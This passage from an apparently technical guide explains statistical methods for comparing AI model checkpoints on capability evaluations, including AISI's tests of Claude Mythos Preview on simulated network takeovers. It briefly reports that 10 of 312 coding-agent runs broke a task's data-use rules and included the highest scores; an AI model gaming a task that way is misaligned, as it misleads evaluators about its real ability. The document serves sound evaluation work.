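Adding tasks helps less if they resemble the ones already in the suite. When tasks come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the score is larger by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. In the earlier example, the 50 invented tasks covered 10 pieces of software with a correlation of 0.5, which gave a standard error of 6.9 points. Writing five more tasks for each piece of software would double the suite but lower the standard error only to 6.6 points. Writing five tasks for each of 10 new pieces of software instead would lower it to 4.9 points.

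Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this on existing benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic contains many variants of each school math problem, made by changing details in a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from its own template and 9.2 points when they came from only 10 templates. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, where tasks from the same software repository have less in common. There, 40 tasks from two repositories were worth about 26 tasks drawn at random. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) reports a related result on the smaller SWE-bench Lite. With 75 percent of the task budget, requiring at least one task from every repository brought the share of undecided comparisons between agents below a 25 percent target, while a proportional minimum did not.

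A developer can estimate these correlations from results it already has. Qiu used 10 randomly chosen public submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict how much wider the spread of scores for 119 others would be if the tasks came from fewer repositories. For the median submission, the prediction was within 3 percent, except when all the tasks came from a single repository. Using 3 submissions worked nearly as well as using 10. Individual submissions varied more, so a developer that plans from an earlier checkpoint should recompute the noise once it has the new results.

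### Run counts from coding agents

Two groups have rearranged the formula for the minimum detectable change to calculate how many runs it takes to tell coding agents apart. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, each side of the comparison needs $2(2.8\,\sigma/\Delta)^2$ runs, or about $16\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

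Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at their median noise level of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Each run is one pass through all 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, so 9 runs are 4,500 attempts per agent. The number of runs needed to detect a 1-point difference ranges from 8 at the lowest noise level they observed to 51 at the highest. These figures account only for run noise, so they apply only to those 500 tasks. On the invented suite, where one pass has a run-noise standard error of 3.6 points, detecting a 2-point change would take 50 passes.

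*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studied a single task, in which coding agents had to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The score was how accurately the finished program ranked late flights above punctual ones. The main experiments ran each of three harnesses 52 times on every model. Replacing the model GLM-5.3 Flash with the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average score by 0.9 times the standard deviation between runs. Detecting an upgrade of that size takes about 21 runs of each model. With one run of each, the smaller model would score higher 28 percent of the time. Differences between harnesses on the same model were smaller. Detecting the largest of them would take 39 runs per harness on one of these two models and 113 on the other.

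A run here is one attempt at one task, so 21 runs is a far smaller experiment than the 9 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues. It also supports a narrower conclusion, because the larger model's advantage fell to 0.44 of a standard deviation when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from a later year. By the same rule, detecting that smaller advantage would take about 80 runs.

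### When long tasks allow only about ten runs

Some agentic tasks cost hundreds of dollars per attempt, so evaluators may be able to afford only ten runs of each. Suppose a checkpoint succeeds in 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 of ten runs on five long tasks, an average of 20 percent (these numbers are also invented). Even if the evaluators want to measure change only on these five tasks, the minimum detectable change between two such checkpoints is about 20 points. They could estimate each task's success rate separately, but ten runs give a poor estimate, and 0 in 10 does not show that success is impossible. They could instead assume that all five tasks have the same success rate, but the 6 in 10 makes that implausible.

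Partial pooling is a compromise. It treats the tasks' success rates as draws from a common distribution and uses all the results to estimate how widely that distribution spreads. In a simplified version, the estimate for task $i$ is a weighted average of its own observed share $q_i$ and the overall average $\bar q$:

$$\hat p_i = w\,q_i + (1-w)\,\bar q, \qquad w = \frac{T}{T + R/K}$$

If the tasks really differ a lot, $T$ is large and each task's estimate stays close to its own result. If run noise could explain most of the apparent differences, the estimates move close to the average. For the five long tasks, $w$ is about 0.7, and the estimates become 6, 13, 13, 20 and 48 percent. The same method, applied to two checkpoints, moves the estimated change on each task towards the average change.

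*HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), does this pooling with hierarchical Bayesian models (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). These models work with log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 100 percent. They can pool at several levels at once, such as runs within tasks, tasks within domains and domains within a model. They also estimate the spread between tasks jointly with the other parameters, so the final intervals include the uncertainty about how much to pool. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) also favour explicit statistical models and use them to estimate the difficulty of individual test items.

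Pooling cannot make up for missing runs when the question is about the average across tasks. With equal numbers of runs per task, the method redistributes information between tasks but adds none about their average, so the five pooled estimates still average 20 percent. According to *HiBayES*, UK AISI's summary of the work, the framework makes reliable evaluation possible with smaller datasets. Luettgau and colleagues' agentic example had ten runs per task, but it covered 165 tasks and 11,650 runs in all, so it doesn't show how the method performs with only a handful of tasks.

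The method also assumes that, before seeing the results, evaluators have no reason to expect some tasks to be easier than others, apart from differences included in the statistical model, such as a difficulty rating. If the AI model under test has just learned a skill that only one task requires, pooling lowers the estimate for that task, as it did from 60 to 48 percent. For a dangerous capability, that outlier may be the most important result, so evaluators should report the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

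The shape of the common distribution also matters. In the agentic example, the agent either always succeeded or always failed on most tasks, and a statistical model that allowed for this fitted the data better than a standard one.

A Bayesian model needs a prior, a distribution that describes what the evaluators believe before seeing the results. Luettgau and colleagues respond to the criticism that priors are subjective by arguing that the choice is at least explicit, so others can challenge it. They recommend checking what results the prior implies before fitting the model. With ten runs, even a prior that looks mild can dominate the estimate. For example, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the log-odds scale is centred on a 50 percent success rate, so after 0 successes in 10 runs of a single task it would still give an estimate of about 16 percent.

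One of Luettgau and colleagues' decision rules is unsafe with so few runs. They treat two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A wide interval can contain a narrow one because the test was imprecise, so a developer using this rule could mistake low power for evidence that nothing changed.

### What to fix before seeing results

All these calculations assume that the results did not influence the design. Before testing a new checkpoint, a developer should therefore write down:

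- The tasks, how it will grade them, and which ones will get extra runs.
- The harness. Trying several and keeping the best is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but then the earlier checkpoint needs the same treatment.
- The number of runs. If evaluators check the result after each of five equal batches and stop as soon as it is significant, the false alarm rate rises from 5 to about 14 percent.
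- The comparison checkpoint. Six checkpoints form 15 pairs, and even if the model never changed, at least one pair would differ significantly more than a third of the time.
- The size of change that matters. Checkpoint B scores 5 points below the danger threshold, so a 5-point rise would be a natural choice there. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend planning for the smallest difference that would change a decision, since differences picked out after seeing the data tend to be too large and make the required number of runs look too small.
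- The rule for excluding runs. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's main experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data, and these included the seven highest scores. Keeping them would have raised the typical standard deviation from 0.0107 to 0.0133, enough to increase the required number of runs by about half.

Evaluators will still notice patterns they had not planned to look for. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka label each result as planned, exploratory or added afterwards. They noticed one unplanned pattern, that the best harness depends on the model, and treat it as something to test again. A developer that sees an unexpected jump on one group of tasks can likewise test it with fresh runs.

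## Deciding whether two checkpoints differ

Evaluators who have run the same tasks on two checkpoints can compare them task by task, which is usually far more precise than comparing two overall scores. In the invented series, suppose the developer planned from the start to compare checkpoint B, which succeeded in 15 percent of runs, with checkpoint C, which succeeded in 11 percent. The calculation has three steps:

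1. For each task $i$, subtract B's share of successes from C's: $d_i = q_{C,i} - q_{B,i}$.
2. Average these changes over all $N$ tasks to get the mean change, $\bar d$.
3. Compute the standard error of the mean change from how much the changes differ between tasks:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}$$

Suppose the changes from B to C look like this:

| Change in successes out of 4 | Change in the task's success share | Number of tasks (invented) |
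|---|---|---|
| −3 | −75 points | 1 |
| −2 | −50 points | 3 |
| −1 | −25 points | 5 |
| 0 | 0 points | 37 |
| +1 | +25 points | 2 |
| +2 | +50 points | 2 |

The mean change is −4 points with a standard error of 3.0 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from −9.8 to +1.8. The fall could easily be due to chance. If the developer had ignored the pairing and combined the standard errors of the two overall scores (4.0 and 3.8 points), the standard error of the change would have been 5.5 points instead of 3.0.

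The standard error is 3.0 points for the wider class of tasks and 2.2 points for these 50 tasks alone. The fall isn't significant with either, though it comes close with the smaller one.

When generalizing to new tasks, the standard error depends on how much the change between checkpoints varies from task to task, and hardly at all on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Of the 37 unchanged tasks, both checkpoints failed 34 in every run and solved two in every run. These 36 tasks are at opposite extremes of difficulty, but they add almost nothing to the standard error because the change was zero on all of them.

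The standard error of a 5-point average gain depends on how the gain is spread across tasks. If training raised the success probability of every task by 5 points, any sample of tasks would show the same gain, and with enough runs the standard error would shrink to zero. If training instead taught the model one skill that raised the probability by 50 points on a tenth of tasks and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would still be 5 points. But a suite of 50 tasks might contain three tasks that need the skill, or eight, so the standard error would be 2.1 points even with unlimited runs.

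When tasks come in groups, Miller adds up the changes within each group before squaring them, as in the clustered formula for a single score. Grouping then increases the standard error only if changes within a group tend to go in the same direction, for instance because the model has learned something about one piece of software.

The 12-point rise from A to F is still significant after accounting for all of this. Its standard error is about 3.3 points if run and task variance are equal and the two checkpoints' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9. If the correlation were only 0.5, the standard error would be 4.7 points, and the rise would still be significant.

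### How much pairing and averaging gain

Wang calculates the gain from averaging, which means running each problem many times and using its average score. The example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them.

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
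| Unpaired, averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging removes the run noise, and pairing removes most of the task noise. When the two are about equal, either method alone halves the variance. (The last column gives observed differences. The minimum detectable changes are about 1.4 times as large.)

Published results often lack this precision. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models gives unpaired 95 percent intervals of around 7 points on such tests. According to Wang, that method can distinguish two models only if they differ by at least about 10 points, and many of the differences in the report are smaller.

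Wang's other example, which is closer to tracking checkpoints, compares the two training runs described earlier, A and B, on SWE-Bench-Verified. B scored higher than A throughout training. To test whether this would hold on other tasks, Wang used the bootstrap, a method that repeatedly draws 500 tasks at random from the existing 500, allowing repeats, and recomputes the result each time. When the analysis ignored the pairing, A scored higher in many of these redrawn sets. The paired analysis gave a z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) of 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the z-score to 3.5.

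That is close to the most that averaging over five checkpoints could achieve. If all the noise were run noise, the z-score would grow by a factor of the square root of five, from 1.7 to 3.8. But averaging compares two stretches of training. It doesn't show that any particular checkpoint of B is better than the matching checkpoint of A, so a developer that must decide about one checkpoint needs repeated runs of that checkpoint.

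Pairing requires results for each task, which developers rarely publish. Wang's rule of thumb for outsiders is that, with one run per task, the paired standard error of a difference is roughly that of a single score, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU using only their overall scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led GPT-4o by 0.8 points, which is 2.2 unpaired standard errors and was not significant after a correction for testing all 36 pairs of models. By Wang's rule, the paired standard error would be about 0.26 points, so the same lead would be about 3 standard errors and would probably remain significant after the correction.

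If a developer has run each task only once, the paired comparison comes down to two counts. Let $W_A$ be the number of tasks that only checkpoint A solved and $W_B$ the number that only checkpoint B solved. Tasks that both solved or both failed drop out, and the z-score is approximately

$$z = \frac{W_B - W_A}{\sqrt{W_A + W_B}}$$

For example, if the newer checkpoint solves 7 tasks that the older one failed and fails 3 that the older one solved, $z$ is 4 divided by the square root of 10, or about 1.3. This value is the same whether the suite has 50 tasks or 500.

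### Small suites and the normal approximation

The intervals above extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. They rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal distribution. Miller recommends this method for evaluations with a large number of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that the intervals are too narrow when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred questions, as many specialised evaluations do.

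Bowyer and colleagues' evidence comes from simulations. They drew true success rates at random between 0 and 100 percent, generated test results from them, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95 percent intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time, and less often with fewer questions. For single scores, the researchers recommend two replacements for the normal approximation, both of which performed well even on very small samples.

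The Wilson interval contains every true rate that would be compatible with the observed one. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ runs, with $z = 1.96$, it is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

The other replacement is a Bayesian interval that starts from a uniform prior, under which every success rate is equally likely before the test. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the posterior for the success rate is a beta distribution with parameters $1+s$ and $1+f$, and the interval covers its middle 95 percent. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the normal approximation gives an interval of 2 to 58 percent, the Wilson method gives 11 to 60 percent, and the Bayesian method gives 11 to 61 percent.

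Most of the simulations drew the true success rates from the same uniform distribution used as the Bayesian method's prior. This favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because its intervals are then correct on average by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, such as ones where models mostly do well or mostly do badly. The Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the normal approximation, and often better.

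For paired comparisons, Bowyer and colleagues found that only Bayesian methods were reliable on small samples. Results from later, broader simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) partly contradict this. Arawjo tested methods for evaluations with fewer than 100 items and built the best ones into a software package, evalstats. The simulations covered synthetic and real benchmark results, including cases where nearly all the differences favour one model.

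For paired yes-or-no results, the Bonett-Price interval did better in the worst cases than Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method and ran much faster. The Bonett-Price method adds one imaginary task that only the older model solved and one that only the newer model solved, then applies the normal formula. Its 95 percent interval contained the true difference at least 90 percent of the time in every scenario. For single yes-or-no scores, Arawjo, like Bowyer and colleagues, recommends the Wilson interval.

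Both groups found that bootstrap intervals perform poorly on small samples. On paired yes-or-no data, none of the versions Arawjo tested reached the intended 95 percent coverage, even with 100 items. This doesn't undermine Wang's analysis of 500 tasks, but a developer with 50 tasks should be careful about software defaults. Chandrahas's package, for example, attaches a bootstrap interval to every paired comparison.

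None of this settles how to analyse a grid like the invented one, with 50 tasks and 4 runs of each. Arawjo's package handles repeated runs, but the paper leaves validating its intervals for them to later work. A permutation test, which Chandrahas's package also offers, is a useful check. If nothing really changed between B and C, each task's score was as likely to rise as to fall. The test therefore repeatedly flips the signs of the score changes at random and counts how often their mean is at least as far from zero as the observed −4 points.

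This gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. For B and C it is 0.25, compared with 0.18 from the normal approximation. Both are above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so the choice of method doesn't affect the conclusion here. It could for a result close to the threshold, and a developer with few tasks shouldn't attach much importance to which side such a result falls on.

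### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

Evaluators of long agentic tasks may have even less data. Arawjo's package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had ten attempts per checkpoint when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026.

The main test was "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and must chain together 32 steps, ending in a full takeover. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI later received a newer checkpoint, which completed it in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

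The simulated attack is a single task, so comparing the checkpoints task by task cannot reduce the noise. The two sets of ten attempts are independent samples, and any conclusion from them applies only to this network.

Fisher's exact test is the standard method for such small counts. There were 9 successes in 20 attempts. If the checkpoints were equally capable, those successes would be spread over the attempts at random, and the probability that the newer checkpoint got $k$ of them would be

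$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{10}{k}\binom{10}{9-k}}{\binom{20}{9}}$$

Summing this for $k$ from 6 to 9 gives 0.185. Doubling it to allow for equally large gaps in the older checkpoint's favour gives a p-value of 0.37, which is far from significant.

The Bayesian calculation sounds much more favourable, giving a probability of 0.90 that the newer checkpoint is better. With uniform priors, the older checkpoint's success rate follows a Beta(4, 8) distribution and the newer one's follows a Beta(7, 5) distribution. Bowyer and colleagues provide code that draws many pairs of rates from two such distributions. The share of pairs in which the newer checkpoint's rate is higher estimates the probability that it is better.

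The 0.37 and the 0.90 do not conflict, because they are probabilities of different things. The 0.37 is the probability of a gap this large if the checkpoints were equally capable, not the probability that they are equally capable. The 0.90 is the probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate, given the observed results and these priors.

The two calculations are also more closely related than they look. Half of the p-value, 0.185, covers gaps in the newer checkpoint's favour. As Bowyer and colleagues explain, the statistician Altham showed in 1969 that this one-sided figure equals the Bayesian probability that the newer checkpoint is not better, under extreme priors. These priors in effect credit the older checkpoint with one success before the test and the newer one with one failure. The probability that the newer checkpoint is better is then 1 − 0.185, or about 0.82.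 A uniform prior credits each checkpoint with one success and one failure, which raises the probability to 0.90. Adding one imaginary attempt per checkpoint noticeably changes the result because each made only ten real attempts.

A probability of 0.90 is still modest evidence, and it depends on independent uniform priors, which suit checkpoints badly. They imply a one in four chance, before any testing, that the two success rates differ by more than 50 points. Someone who expects two checkpoints of one model to be similar should arrive at a probability closer to 0.50, unless they also expect the later one to be better. The size of the improvement is even less certain than its direction, with a 95 percent interval from about −13 to +60 points under the uniform priors. If the true rates were 30 and 60 percent, detecting the difference with 80 percent power would take about 40 attempts per checkpoint.

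Other results make a real improvement more likely. The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's other simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. The earlier checkpoint had got stuck in the network's ordinary office systems, before reaching the industrial controls that are the simulation's main focus.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports a record of 0 of 10 on Cooling Tower for all other models. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, Fisher's test on this network alone gives a p-value of 0.21. Combining both networks in one exact test gives about 0.07. That result warrants some caution because the networks were combined after the fact, but it is much stronger evidence than the first network provides alone.

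The three completions of Cooling Tower also prove that the newer checkpoint can complete this attack, which a comparison of rates doesn't show. The older checkpoint may also have been able to complete it, since a checkpoint with a true success rate of 15 percent would fail ten times in a row about one time in five.

Counting completed steps could reveal more than counting completed attacks. The earlier checkpoint completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that round of tests. Since three attempts reached all 32 steps, the seven unfinished ones must have averaged about 18. For the newer checkpoint, AISI plots average steps against the number of tokens used, with a band that runs from the worst run to the best and is not a confidence interval. This curve helps show whether a checkpoint gets further with the same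 number of tokens.

Evaluators could compare the two checkpoints more precisely by using the step counts of individual attempts. They would have to treat each attempt as one observation, because the steps form a chain and an attempt that gets stuck at step 12 also fails all the later ones. Counting ten attempts at the 32 steps as 320 separate observations would greatly exaggerate the evidence. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from this simulation, groups the steps into 9 milestones.

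An early version of Mythos Preview scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. The "April" version was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). The overlap between these intervals doesn't show that the April version and GPT-5.5 are equally capable, because both intervals compare a model with the same trend, so some of their uncertainty is shared and would cancel in a direct comparison.

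The index includes AISI's results on The Last Ones and on shorter hacking tasks, so it doesn't independently confirm AISI's findings. It leaves out the newer checkpoint's result on Cooling Tower, for which AISI gave no average number of steps. Some of the evidence is new, though. Epoch AI attributes much of the April version's lead to large gains on several benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. But some benchmarks have results for only one of the two versions, so the index doesn't compare them on the same set of tests.

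All of this assumes that the labels refer to the same versions. AISI's first report describes testing before deployment, and its later one refers only to "a newer checkpoint". Epoch AI identifies that checkpoint as the April version, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April to help them secure their software. The early version was an internal checkpoint. According to Epoch AI, some people mixed up the two and relied on results from the early version to argue that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5.

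The token budgets also match. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in its first test of the simulated networks and gives the same limit in its later report. The 2.5-million-token limit in that report applies to a separate suite of shorter tasks. Checking the budgets is essential because AISI found that scores on the networks keep rising with the budget, so a larger budget alone could have produced an apparent improvement. Neither report mentions a change of harness between the two tests.

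The newer checkpoint is probably more capable, but the rise from 3 to 6 completions is only a small part of the evidence. Someone who had seen only that result would have had good reason to ask for more attempts.

### When a difference is not significant

The data that gave a p-value of 0.37 are also compatible with an improvement of 60 points, so a developer would be wrong to conclude from the p-value alone that the checkpoint had not changed.

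To support a claim of no change, a developer needs an equivalence test. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest change too small to matter, and then tests whether the true change lies inside it. The usual method is two one-sided tests, one against a rise as large as the margin and one against an equally large fall. If each test has a 5 percent error rate, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies within the margin.

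For checkpoints B and C, the mean change was −4 points with a standard error of 3.0, so the 90 percent interval runs from about −9 to +1. With a margin of 5 points, the developer can't claim that the two are equivalent. It can't claim that they differ either. The table shows this result beside three others:

| Change and standard error (invented) | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 5 points |
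|---|---|---|---|
| +8, SE 2.0 | +4.1 to +11.9 | +4.7 to +11.3 | A real rise, probably large enough to matter |
| −4, SE 3.0 | −9.9 to +1.9 | −8.9 to +0.9 | Undecided |
| +1, SE 1.5 | −1.9 to +3.9 | −1.5 to +3.5 | No change large enough to matter |
| +2, SE 0.8 | +0.4 to +3.6 | +0.7 to +3.3 | A real rise, but too small to matter |

The last row is possible because statistical significance doesn't measure the size of a difference. Wang gives the example of two models, one with a 60 percent chance of success on each of 100 questions and the other with a 61 percent chance. With one run per question, the standard error of the difference is 7 points, too large to detect a one-point difference. With enough runs, the one-point difference becomes significant, as would any consistent difference, however small. Wang concludes that evaluators need a separate standard for how large a difference has to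 be to matter. The margin of an equivalence test is one such standard.

Poor data can't make an equivalence test pass, because noise widens the interval until it won't fit inside the margin. Passing therefore requires a fairly large amount of data. If the true change is zero, the margin must be about 2.9 standard errors for an 80 percent chance of passing. With a margin of 5 points and the variances assumed for the invented suite, the developer would need about 9 runs of each of the 50 tasks to show equivalence on those tasks alone. To show it for the wider class of tasks, the developer would need about 150 tasks with 4 runs each.

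A developer worried about dangerous capabilities may only need to rule out a rise, in which case one of the two one-sided tests is enough. The upper end of the 90 percent interval for the change from B to C is about +1 point, so the developer can exclude a rise of 5 points with 95 percent confidence, even though it can't say whether the capability fell or stayed the same. It would have to choose this test before seeing the results.

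An equivalence claim can be worthless if the margin is too wide. With a margin of 15 points, almost any two neighbouring checkpoints in the invented series would count as unchanged, even though the danger threshold is only 5 points above checkpoint B. Small changes can also add up. If each of five successive updates raises the success rate by 4 points, every checkpoint is within 5 points of the one before it, but the last is 20 points above the first. The developer should therefore also compare each new checkpoint with a fixed earlier one.

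Even a sound equivalence result covers only the average. If a model gained 40 points on five tasks and lost 40 points on five others, the mean change would be zero, but the five gains might be on the most dangerous tasks in the suite. The developer could detect this by checking whether changes on individual tasks vary much more than run noise alone could explain, and could then run those ten tasks again.

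## Success rates close to 0 or 100 percent

A dangerous capability often first appears as a rare success, because the tasks used to test for it tend to be long. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, as in AISI's simulated corporate network, and a single mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time would complete the attack about once in 1,300 attempts. At 90 percent per step, it would succeed in about 3 percent of attempts, and at 95 percent, in about 19 percent.

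Real agents can often recover from a mistake, so their success rates usually rise less steeply than this. But *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) makes the same general point, that a slight improvement in an agent's error rate can greatly increase its overall performance. A model may therefore score zero or close to it on a long task for much of its development.

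### What zero successes show

If a checkpoint fails every run, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which, as Bowyer and colleagues point out, wrongly suggests certainty. The failures do set an upper limit on the true success rate, though. If that rate is $p$, the probability of $n$ independent failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95 percent upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

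$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation $3/n$ is called the "rule of three". *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) mentions it as a tool from emergency medicine, where doctors need to judge the risk of complications they have not yet seen.

| Result | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that limit |
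|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 99.7% |
| 0 of 200 | 1.5% | 78% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |

Ten failures in a row are thus compatible with a model that would almost certainly succeed for an attacker who tried 100 times.

If a checkpoint in the invented series had failed all 200 of its runs, the 1.5 percent limit would apply to its average success rate on the 50 tasks in the suite. For the wider class of tasks, the limit could be as high as 5.8 percent, because repeated runs of the same task may add no information, leaving effectively 50 observations.

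A test with no successes is also hard to obtain, even when a model's true success rate is very low. A developer needs 299 failures in a row to support the claim that the rate is below 1 percent. According to *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026), a model with a true rate of 0.5 percent would produce such a streak only about 22 percent of the time. Developers should therefore expect a few successes and plan to compute an interval from them.

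Comparing two checkpoints is even harder. Distinguishing a 1 percent success rate from a 2 percent one with 80 percent power takes about 2,300 runs per checkpoint. Distinguishing 25 percent from 50 percent, which is also a doubling, takes about 55. Going from 1 to 2 percent can still matter a great deal, because it raises the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts from 63 to 87 percent.

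### Repeated attempts and pass@k

The probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds is called pass@k. For a suite of tasks, evaluators average it over the tasks:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Pass@4, the share of tasks solved at least once in four runs, can't be calculated from the average success rate alone. Checkpoint B in the invented series succeeds in 15 percent of runs. If every task had that success rate, pass@4 would be 48 percent. But B solved only 14 of the 50 tasks at least once, so its pass@4 is 28 percent.

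With $n$ runs of a task, $c$ of them successful, the standard estimate is the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs that contain a success:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses this estimator for business tasks and credits it to Chen and colleagues (2021). For the two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, which had 3 and 6 successes in ten attempts each at The Last Ones, the estimator gives a pass@3 of 71 and 97 percent. These figures come from the same 20 attempts, so they are no better evidence that the newer checkpoint improved than the success counts are.

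Bjarnason and colleagues describe pass@k as an optimistic bound on an agent's performance, and recommend reporting it alongside a pessimistic bound, pass^k, the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. Which is more relevant depends on the threat. Pass@k suits an attacker who can easily try many times and can tell when an attempt has worked, such as someone looking for a way to exploit a program on their own computer. It is much less suitable if the first failed attempt alerts the defenders, or if the attacker can't check the result, as might be true of a novice following instructions for making a biological weapon.

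Pass@k assumes that someone can check the attempts and pick out a good one, an assumption that is easy to overlook. On a multiple-choice test, it mostly rewards guessing when $k$ is large. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) separates coverage, which is whether a correct solution appears anywhere in an agent's run, from selection, which is whether the agent submits that solution. Like pass@k, coverage is the success rate that a perfect selector could achieve.

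The formula for pass@k also assumes that attempts at a task are independent. That is reasonable for fresh runs under fixed conditions, but an attacker's attempts may share a cause of failure, such as software that the model cannot install on the attacker's machine. Trying again then helps less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each failure, however, could do better than pass@k.

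The standard estimate requires at least $k$ runs per task, which rules out a direct estimate of pass@100 for most agentic tests. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, extrapolate from fewer runs. Their method assumes that success probabilities across tasks follow a mixture of up to four beta distributions, and it fits the mixture to the number of successes on each task. For a single beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the result for any $k$ is

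$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\text{B}(\alpha,\beta+k)}{\text{B}(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where B is the beta function.

Tironi and colleagues tested the approach on mathematics and science benchmarks with 80 recorded trials per task. They used 5 trials to predict performance over 60 attempts and compared the predictions with estimates from all 80. They averaged the errors for two measures, pass^60 and the mean of pass@1 through pass@60. On one set of competition problems, the average error was 4.8 points, compared with 12.9 for a simpler method that treats each task's observed success share as its true rate. On 3,600 science questions, it was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7 for the simpler method. With only 30 tasks, the 95 percent intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. Direct estimates were more accurate when each task already had at least $k$ runs.

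Estimates of dangerous capabilities are weakest for tasks with no successes. A beta distribution with parameters 0.15 and 0.85 fits checkpoint B's results well. It gives the observed pass@4 of 28 percent and predicts a pass@100 of 55 percent. But with four runs per task, the developer can't tell whether the 36 unsolved tasks are hard or impossible for the model. If they are all impossible, pass@100 stays at 28 percent. The gap between 28 and 55 percent comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the distribution near zero, where the developer has the least data.

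### Credit for completed steps

The simplest form of partial credit is a count of completed steps, like the one AISI uses on its simulated networks. A more formal version is the milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues proposed in 2024 and Højmark and colleagues later tested. Evaluators divide a task into ordered steps and start the agent at each one as if it had already completed all the earlier ones. They then multiply the success rates:

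$$P(\text{task}) = P(\text{step }1)\times P(\text{step }2 \mid \text{step }1)\times\cdots$$

Suppose a task has four steps, each with a success rate of 20 percent once the previous ones are done. The whole task then succeeds 0.16 percent of the time, and 100 full attempts would have an 85 percent chance of producing no successes. A hundred attempts at each step would produce about 20 successes per step, and multiplying the four measured rates would typically give an estimate within about 40 percent of the true value.

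Højmark and colleagues compared milestone estimates with the results of 100 full attempts at each of ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The method worked well when success required getting every milestone right in the prescribed order, and only one task's actual solve rate fell outside its 97.5 percent interval. When any attempt with a correct final answer counted as a success, the estimates were consistently too low, and seven of the ten solve rates fell outside their intervals.

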